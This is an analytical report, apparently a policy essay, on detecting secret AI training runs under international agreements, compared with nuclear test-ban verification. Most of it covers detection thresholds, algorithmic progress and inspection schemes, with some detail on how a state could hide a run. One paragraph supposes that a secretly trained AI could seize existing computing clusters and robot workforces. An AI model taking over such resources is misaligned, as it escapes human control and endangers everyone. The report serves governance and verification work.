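One advantage for the training evader is that it needs only one successful run to produce a model, whereas a new nuclear weapon usually takes several risky tests. The evader can then copy the model and use the copies wherever it has suitable chips. Developing the method may take many smaller runs, but these are easier to hide than the final one.

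### When a late and weaker model is still worth having

An evader needs a model that is useful to it or better than what its rivals have under the agreement, even if someone could have trained a better one in an unrestricted world. If all legal runs had to stay below 10^25 FLOP, 4.5 months on 10,000 H100-equivalents would produce a run five times the limit, which is about one year's growth in training compute at the recent rate. Two years on the same chips would produce a run 25 times the limit, or about two years' growth. The model would be late by the standards of today's competition, but it could still be ahead of every legal one.

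A secret training run is less valuable if legal developers keep advancing. One of the scenario's authors argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the monitored data centers would have far more chips. Under a complete halt, he thought, the same project might matter a great deal. By 2040 it could have improved its methods tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while no one else had advanced.

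A reader answered that a complete halt would also leave a secret project with fewer resources. If the world had dismantled its chip industry, even a very capable AI would have to build factories and robots before it could change the balance of power, and other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, a secretly trained AI could try to take over large computing clusters and a robot workforce that already existed. Both arguments seem plausible. A halt makes it easier for a small project to get ahead but harder for it to turn that lead into power.

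Some purposes do not require a lead. A government that wanted a model for a particular military or intelligence task would care whether the model could do the task, and might accept a delay of a year or two. Whether a run of 5×10^25 FLOP is enough depends on the task and the methods available, so there is no fixed number of FLOP at which cheating stops being worthwhile.

An evader might also have cheaper options than a secret training run. It could steal a finished model's parameters, or use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. The AI Futures Project lists both among the problems that need more research, and its scenario depends on the participating countries eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent theft. If they can't prevent it, an evader might avoid most of the cost of a secret training run and need hidden chips mainly to use the stolen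 model.

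## Will training runs become easier or harder to see?

The most advanced training runs will probably stay easy to notice, because the leading developers keep building larger sites. But a model of any given ability is becoming easier to train out of sight. A developer can now match an older model with far less computing, on chips that use less power, so a smaller site is enough. Nuclear tests, by contrast, have become easier to detect. A one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as hard as it did in 1960, and better instruments have lowered the detection threshold from a few kilotons in the 1950s to well under one.

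### How fast the computing requirement falls

Better training methods and better data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. One way to measure it is to pick a test score, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and see how quickly the compute needed fell.

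The best-known estimate is that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures, a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate in *The Price of Progress* is based on what users pay to run models, not on the computing used to train them.

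Several newer estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Berkeley research institute MIRI, examined models from 2023 to 2025. It found a median fall of 16-fold a year across ability levels, and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Ho has also revised his view, and in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* he gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

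At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the rate at about 1.6-fold. That figure is for fixed data and model size, so it excludes any savings from changing either.

The range is so wide partly because few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could read such a pair as a fivefold improvement in efficiency every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. But the two models came from different companies, and one company may have had better methods all along.

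### When a run drops below 10 MW

Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the computing that chips deliver per watt rises 1.6-fold. The power needed to train the same model in the same time then falls by 3 × 1.6, or 4.8-fold a year. The time until a run drops below the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably find a site is:

years = ln(starting power ÷ 10 MW) ÷ ln(4.8)

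The power required for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP starts at 32 MW and falls below 10 MW in about nine months. For a run the size of Grok 4's, it starts at 161 MW and takes about 21 months to fall below 10 MW.

The 1.6-fold rate for chips is probably a little high. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4-fold. Data on the largest sites support the lower figure. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten. Together these imply that computing per megawatt has risen about 1.4-fold a year. Using that rate adds only a month or two to the results, whereas the uncertainty about algorithmic progress changes them a great deal:

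| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source of the rate | Yearly fall in power, with 1.4-fold better chips | 32 MW run reaches 10 MW | 161 MW run reaches 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 2.2-fold | 17 months | 41 months |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 study | 4.2-fold | 10 months | 23 months |
| 10-fold | Ho's 2026 best guess | 14-fold | 5 months | 13 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest figure | 84-fold | 3 months | 8 months |

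Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the tenfold rate is right, a developer with current methods and chips could already match it on less than 10 MW. At the threefold rate, that will become possible in mid-2027.

Better sensors could offset some of this, but they would have to improve very quickly. To keep up with a 4.2-fold yearly fall, satellites that can now find sites as small as 10 MW would have to find 2.4 MW sites in one year and 0.6 MW sites in two. Seismic monitoring took about half a century to lower its threshold by a factor of between five and thirty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether small sites are hard to find because of today's methods or because of a limit that no method can overcome.

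### Savings an evader might not get

An evader with a fixed stock of old chips benefits only from better methods. If these improve threefold a year, the 32 MW run would need about 13 months to drop below 10 MW, and the 161 MW run about 30. Tracking new chips therefore slows the decline in the power a run needs, but can't stop it.

Some improvements in methods may also help less in a small run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. As Ho recounts, the transformer needed about a sixth as much computing as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and about a twenty-sixth at 3×10^16. If that trend is extended to 10^23 FLOP, the saving is more than 20,000-fold. On this account, much of the measured progress came from applying more computing to a few good ideas, so an evader who made a run smaller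 would lose part of the benefit.

There is little evidence for this. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 extrapolates the trend by a factor of 100,000. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, which better data would explain more easily.

Distillation also accounts for some of the fall. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. An evader can therefore use distillation to catch up with models whose answers it can obtain, but distillation would help much less in reaching an ability that no existing model has.

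### The largest runs keep growing

Epoch AI reports that, as of 2025, the power required to train frontier models was doubling every year. Other trends imply a roughly similar rate. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and dividing that by 1.4 for more energy-efficient chips and by 1.4 for longer runs gives about 2.6-fold annual growth in power.

The sites are growing to match. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for its computers, more than a hundred times the satellite limit. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have more than twice as much in 2028. Epoch AI has also studied spreading a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, which would still average more than 800 MW each.

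This growth may slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the largest runs would use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if the trend continued. Under the assumptions used here, a nine-month run 3,000 times the size of Grok 4's would need about 30 gigawatts even with five years of better chips, roughly the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Even if growth stopped today, the leading sites would still be far too large to miss in satellite images.

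The best model doesn't always come from the largest training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run. Epoch AI expected this to be an exception.

As frontier training runs grow, they become easier to detect, but this mainly helps observers catch an evader who wants to match the leaders, since that would take a site of hundreds of megawatts. It helps much less against one who would settle for what the leaders had two years earlier. Large, visible runs do give other governments some warning, because if one produces a model with a dangerous ability, they can expect that ability to come within reach of smaller, less visible sites, perhaps within a year or two.

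### More data centers to search through

Seismologists looking for nuclear tests search through much the same background of earthquakes every year, but the background for AI training runs is growing fast. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the power demand of data centers above 100 MW announced in 2025 was double that of the year before. Uptime Institute, which studies the data center industry, expects half of the proposals to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so about a quarter of the planned power would come into use. If the same fraction applied to both years, the power used would still double.

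Most of this growth does not make a hidden 10 MW site harder to recognize, because nobody would confuse it with a campus fifty times larger. False alarms are more likely to come from ordinary data centers of 5 to 50 MW, and doubling their number would double the inspections wasted on them.

Very large sites create a different problem because a forbidden run could take place inside one. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4% of the 818,000 that Epoch AI estimates New Carlisle has. Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator could hide a larger share, 5.9% of a machine's capacity, even from a monitor with extensive access. At a site twice as large as New Carlisle, the run would take up only 2%. As sites grow, satellites will find them more easily, but a run of a fixed size inside them will become harder to notice.

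### Ability gained after the main run

Developers used to put nearly all of a model's computing into pre-training, the long main run on a large body of text. They now use more for reinforcement learning, and they let finished models work longer on each answer. According to Ho, one study found that early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, needed roughly a tenth as much training compute to get the same results on some science and mathematics tests. If that saving carried over to other tasks, a developer who once needed a 10^26 FLOP run for a certain result might get it from a 10^25 FLOP run and make up the difference with later computing.

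The stages after pre-training can use little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pre-training compute. For a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 10^24 FLOP, which a 10 MW site could complete in about three days. An evader who started from a published model would need to hide only the fine-tuning run.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. But he adds that if a model became dangerous only after a lot of computing on each problem, it might still need a large cluster. A shift toward inference therefore doesn't always make the computing harder to find, though it does make its purpose harder to identify, because the same activity at a large data center could be ordinary customer service.

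*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the compute thresholds in existing rules and found that they all apply to training, without creating any duty for inference. Scher and Thiergart think future international agreements may need to cover inference or post-training.

### What this means for a limit in FLOP

The table compares three kinds of limit, all starting at 10^26 FLOP. The assumptions are that each year the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third, frontier runs grow fivefold, and chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per watt.

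| Kind of limit | Limit after two years | Power for a 90-day run at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 16 MW |
| Lowered to cover the same ability | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 1.8 MW |
| Raised with the frontier | 2.5×10^27 FLOP | about 410 MW |

If the limit stays fixed, violations become harder to see only as fast as chips improve. The power needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about three and a half years to fall below 10 MW. But after two years, a legal run just under the limit could produce a model that would have needed 9×10^26 FLOP two years earlier. The limit would also apply to more and more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. An agency would have to process more lawful runs each year while the limit did less to restrict what developers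 could build.

Barnett argues that governments would have to lower the limit if models below it became dangerous. This would keep the rule aimed at the same ability, but within two years a forbidden run could draw only about as much power as a hospital. If the trend continued, in about nine and a half years a single H100 could do the work of today's 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. At the tenfold rate, that point would come in about four and a half years. Nobody knows whether methods can improve that far. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable before then, and he proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of such restrictions still needs to be measured. They expect searches for hidden sites to fail before monitoring of known chips does, because a monitor can check each known chip however small the forbidden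 run is.

A limit that rises with the frontier is by far the easiest to enforce from a distance. A run that violated it would draw 410 MW, which would require one of the larger data centers in the world. But a run the size of Grok 4's, five times over the limit at the start, would be legal after one year. This might suit a government that mainly wants to monitor whoever is ahead, but it would not prevent AI from gaining any particular ability.

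Such a limit also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers of closed models often don't disclose. If countries agreed to stop the largest runs from growing, the limit would stop rising too. Like any other fixed limit, it would then become less effective over time as better methods let developers do more while staying under it.

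## What would a monitoring system for training need in order to match the one for tests?

To match the test-ban system, a monitoring system for training would need shared data, measured detection thresholds, and a right to inspect suspicious sites. The United States and China, which host about four-fifths of AI computing power, have agreed on none of these. A government that suspects another of a secret nuclear test can check data from a permanent sensor network that more than 180 states share, but if it suspects a secret training run, it has to rely on commercial satellite images, company disclosures and its own intelligence services.

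### What the test ban provides

The CTBTO's data make accusations easier to check. When the United States accused China of testing at Lop Nor, Floyd could say publicly what the station in Kazakhstan had recorded and how little anyone could conclude from it. No international body could do the same for an accusation about a data center. The nearest equivalent is a public database from Epoch AI, which chooses the sites it studies and has found few in China.

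The treaty would also let any member request an on-site inspection after a suspicious event, based on sensor data, its own intelligence or both. If 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approved, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers for evidence such as aftershocks and radioactive gas. No state has been able to use this provision, because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not.

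### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would begin by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents.

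Neither arrangement includes any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The article compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a voluntary measure meant to prevent misunderstandings. Such measures can give some warning if a state suddenly departs from what others expect, but states can easily abandon them. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

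The plans became slightly more specific in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Comparing tests could make declared models safer, but it would not help either side find an undeclared one. The incident channel also depends on each government reporting its own problems.

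Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions monitoring AI training.

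A separate American measure may reveal more about who uses the chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent such chips legally in places like Malaysia. To comply, cloud companies will presumably have to check their customers more closely. But this is an export restriction that China opposes, and it gives neither government a right to inspect anything in the other's territory.

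### Which steps the proposals would repair

A monitor has to detect a hidden site, locate it, identify what its chips are doing and establish who is responsible. The main proposals mostly improve different steps in this process.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into checking declared computing and making sure no large-scale computing goes undeclared. Three of its six layers use equipment: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. These would mainly help with identification, since a monitor could compare the recordings with what the operator says it ran. The other three layers are whistleblower programs, national intelligence and staff interviews. They could help with every step, including finding undeclared sites.

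The report argues that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. This is more plausible for declared sites than for undeclared ones. A device attached to known chips can't detect chips that a state didn't declare, and built-in features don't help with older chips that lack them. Verification at undeclared sites would therefore depend mostly on the layers that use people and intelligence.

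Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could make identification less necessary by dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. At 40% of maximum speed, 128 H100 chips complete about 4×10^23 FLOP in 90 days, so a single group would take more than seven months to reach even 10^24 FLOP. An operator might still find ways to train with less communication, and inspectors would need access to the site to install and check the limits.

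They also describe an accounting method. The operator declares what every chip did, and a monitor repeats a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust. If the results match, the monitor checks whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. With 10,000 H100-equivalents over 90 days, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about a third of the available time, so the operator would have to account for more than two-thirds. At New Carlisle, with about 818,000 H100-equivalents, the same run would take only 0.4% of the time, so the operator would have to account for 99.6%. The largest sites therefore need the most precise accounts, although they are the easiest to find.

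The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes identification simpler by prohibiting any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An inspector who found a larger undeclared cluster would not have to show that it had trained a model. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. A cluster of 16 H100 chips would need about five years to reach the higher limit but only 18 days to reach the lower one, so the cluster rule enforces the ban much better than it enforces the approval requirement. The rule also makes detection harder, because the smallest forbidden cluster is hundreds of times below the limit of satellite detection.

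In a 2026 report on managing the risks of automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urges American intelligence agencies to learn to find large concentrations of foreign chips, and work out what they are used for, without the other country's help. The agencies would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and supply-chain records. This would mainly improve detection and location. The institute recommends it partly because governments may want an agreement before technical methods for verifying AI computing are ready. By optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on those methods.

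Unilateral monitoring needs no consent, but its results are hard to share. An agency that reveals how it found a site may lose the source, and other countries may not believe an accusation without the evidence. The United States already has this problem with its monitoring of nuclear tests.

Attributing a training run to its developer gets less attention. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies would check for the notification before providing the chips. This would link each declared run to a named developer. A developer could avoid the check by renting chips in a country that had not joined, and a government with its own data center would not need a cloud company.

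A monitoring system would also need evidence of how often its methods fail. IFP proposes a contest in which teams receive computing clusters, some of them under 1 MW, and try to break mock agreements without the others noticing. This would test methods for monitoring known clusters but not show how well anyone can find a hidden one. IFP's model is Project Vela, the American research program to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Vela included the Salmon and Sterling explosions, which were used to measure how much a cavity muffles a test. A closer equivalent for AI would be to disguise a 10 MW data center and ask analysts who don't know where it is to find it.

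### Registries, meters, inspections and informants

Several proposals rely on the same four measures, which differ greatly in how much consent they need and how soon they could start.

| Measure | What it observes | Consent needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Makers and owners must report, and hosts must allow checks | Reports and manual counts could begin now; chips that prove their own location need further development |
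| Meters on declared sites | Whether the chips are training and roughly how much they compute | The host must allow installation and protect the meters from tampering | Tested in simulations and on small numbers of chips |
| Challenge inspections | Buildings, equipment and chips at a suspected site | The host must accept the duty in advance and open the site when asked | Needs no new technology, but needs an agreement and trained inspectors |
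| Whistleblower programs | Whatever an insider knows, including undeclared sites | None to receive a report; legal protection depends on the host | Could begin soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at another state's request. It is the closest equivalent of the inspections in the test-ban treaty, and it could settle cases that remote evidence leaves open, such as a factory with suspicious cooling towers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to make an accusation that could be wrong or could prompt one in return. A treaty right to inspect may therefore be much less useful than it looks.

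A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. In 1993 North Korea rejected an IAEA request to visit two sites thought to hold nuclear waste. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that other countries could presume a violation after such a refusal, or that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. A refusal would then be evidence, though weaker evidence than a count of the chips inside the site, because the state might be protecting military secrets that have nothing to do with AI.

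Whistleblower programs can reveal sites that give off no useful signal. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three informants shared $83 million after helping to expose the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. In the invented example of a 9.5-month project known to 100 people, if such rewards raised each person's chance of revealing it from 0.5% to 2% a year, the chance of exposure would rise from 33% to about 80%. If only 20 people knew, the chance of exposure at the 2% rate would be 27%.

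But American law protected the informants in the Merrill Lynch case. A worker on a secret state project might face prison, and the government might block any contact with foreigners. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews to give employees a chance to speak. Interviews only reach people the monitor knows about and the host makes available, which probably excludes the staff of an undeclared site. An escaped employee or a spy may be a more realistic source of information about such a site.

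### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

The discovery of undeclared nuclear plants is the best evidence of what human sources and intelligence can find. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. The plant had probably been under construction for one to two years, and no centrifuges there were enriching uranium yet. Analysts outside government then identified the site in commercial satellite images, and IAEA inspectors visited early in 2003. Journalists have disputed whether the exiles found the plant through their own contacts or got the information from a foreign intelligence service.

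The second plant, at Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. The American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, four days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. American officials said their intelligence services had followed the project for several years, and they believed Iran reported the site because it had learned the site was no longer secret. The IAEA later obtained commercial satellite images showing construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Judging by those images, construction had gone on for at least three years before the public or the IAEA knew. Iran began enriching uranium there more than two years after the disclosure.

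Both plants were discovered before they had produced anything, and a monitor of AI would want to find a site that early too. But a data center can be ready much sooner than these plants were. If a hidden site took 20 months to build, like the first building at Horinger, and then trained a model for 90 days, the run would end about 23 months after construction began. Information that arrived as quickly as it did for Natanz would probably come in time, while information that took three years would come more than a year too late. These are also only two of the plants that somebody found, so they can't show what share of secret plants stay hidden.

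In some respects a data center resembles an enrichment plant more than a nuclear test. Both are lasting facilities with lawful uses that an operator can also misuse. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a data center can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Unlike a nuclear test, misuse of either facility produces no signal that can be detected around the world. Monitors of both therefore keep accounts of a scarce input, uranium or chips, and search for facilities outside those accounts. IFP makes this comparison when it urges intelligence agencies to track computing power as they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

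The comparison with centrifuges also has limits. Missing AI chips are harder to notice than missing centrifuges, because companies sell chips by the million and few states can obtain centrifuges. A large data center may be easier to see than a centrifuge plant because it gives off more heat. A more serious problem is the lack of evidence of past use. Enrichment leaves tiny particles of uranium on walls and equipment, and IAEA inspectors found highly enriched particles at Natanz in 2003. A training run leaves no such residue, and once its operator has erased the files, an inspector may find only ordinary chips that could have been used for anything.

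### What several methods catch together

Since every method misses some cases, most proposals combine several. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes in one slice fall over solid parts of another. Suppose three methods each miss half of all hidden sites. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same site is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight

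The result is much worse if the same concealment measures defeat all three methods. Suppose that 30% of hidden sites are concealed so well that no method finds them, and that each method independently misses two-sevenths of the rest. Each still misses half of all sites, but together they miss 0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)³, or about 32%. Adding more methods with the same weakness could not bring this below 30%.

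The six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* may share more weaknesses than its description of them as "largely independent" suggests. Whistleblower programs and interviews both fail if a small, loyal staff keeps quiet, and human intelligence may fail for the same reason. The three equipment-based layers all have trouble with chips that never entered the monitored system. Disguising a cluster as a factory can defeat both satellite images and electricity records. The most useful additional method would be one that fails for a different reason, such as a chip registry alongside satellite images. The registry would still show that chips were missing if a building hid the cluster from satellites.

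Evading one detection method sometimes makes another more effective. Testing a nuclear weapon in a cavity can muffle the explosion but leak more gas. Similarly, splitting a data center into smaller sites makes it harder to detect by satellite but requires more staff who might reveal it.

Combining methods also affects false alarms. If each of three methods wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites and a monitor investigates every alarm, about 3% of those sites will need a visit, or 30 out of 1,000. Requiring at least two methods to agree reduces this to about 0.03%, or less than one site, but the monitor would then find only half of the hidden sites, no more than with a single method. It would probably be better to follow up each alarm with stricter checks, starting with records and fresh images and inspecting only the cases that remain. This requires the right to inspect and enough time to finish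 the checks before the training run ends.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and cost

Governments and companies may refuse monitoring because it could expose their models, methods or customers' data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data center's location or computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. This is a fairly weak objection for sites above 100 MW, because anyone can already find many of them in commercial satellite images. Secrecy is a stronger objection to equipment that examines the computations a data center runs.

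Monitors could limit what they learn. A power meter doesn't need to record any data or code, and a chip with confidential-computing features can run an agreed test on a model while showing the monitor only the result. The board also suggests neutral data centers that both sides build and guard together. However, it doubts that existing chips could protect secrets against every technique a state could use. For now, a host that wants its secrets strongly protected would have to accept cruder monitoring, such as counting chips and limiting the connections between them.

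Sovereignty may be the harder objection. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. According to War on the Rocks, great powers have shown little interest in new arms control since New START expired in February 2026, and they are reluctant to accept limits on AI because its military value is uncertain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their agreement.

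Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before, when each side gained the same access to the other's sites. To reassure the United States and China, the draft agreement would put both on its executive council and let each verify compliance independently. This might satisfy the two governments with the most chips, but it gives other governments less reason to trust the system. Limiting inspections to large sites would also make them easier to accept, but would leave small clusters outside the system.

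The cost depends mostly on whether monitoring requires new chips. The CTBTO spends roughly $130 million a year, less than 2% of the price of the hardware at xAI's first Colossus site in March 2025. A satellite program for known data centers could cost even less. But on-chip verification might require owners to replace insecure chips. At $45,000 per H100, replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $900 billion, although newer chips would provide the same computing power for less. Devices that inspectors can attach to existing chips would avoid most of that expense. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one type in under two years, but the experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about hardware-based verification between states. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions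 of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.
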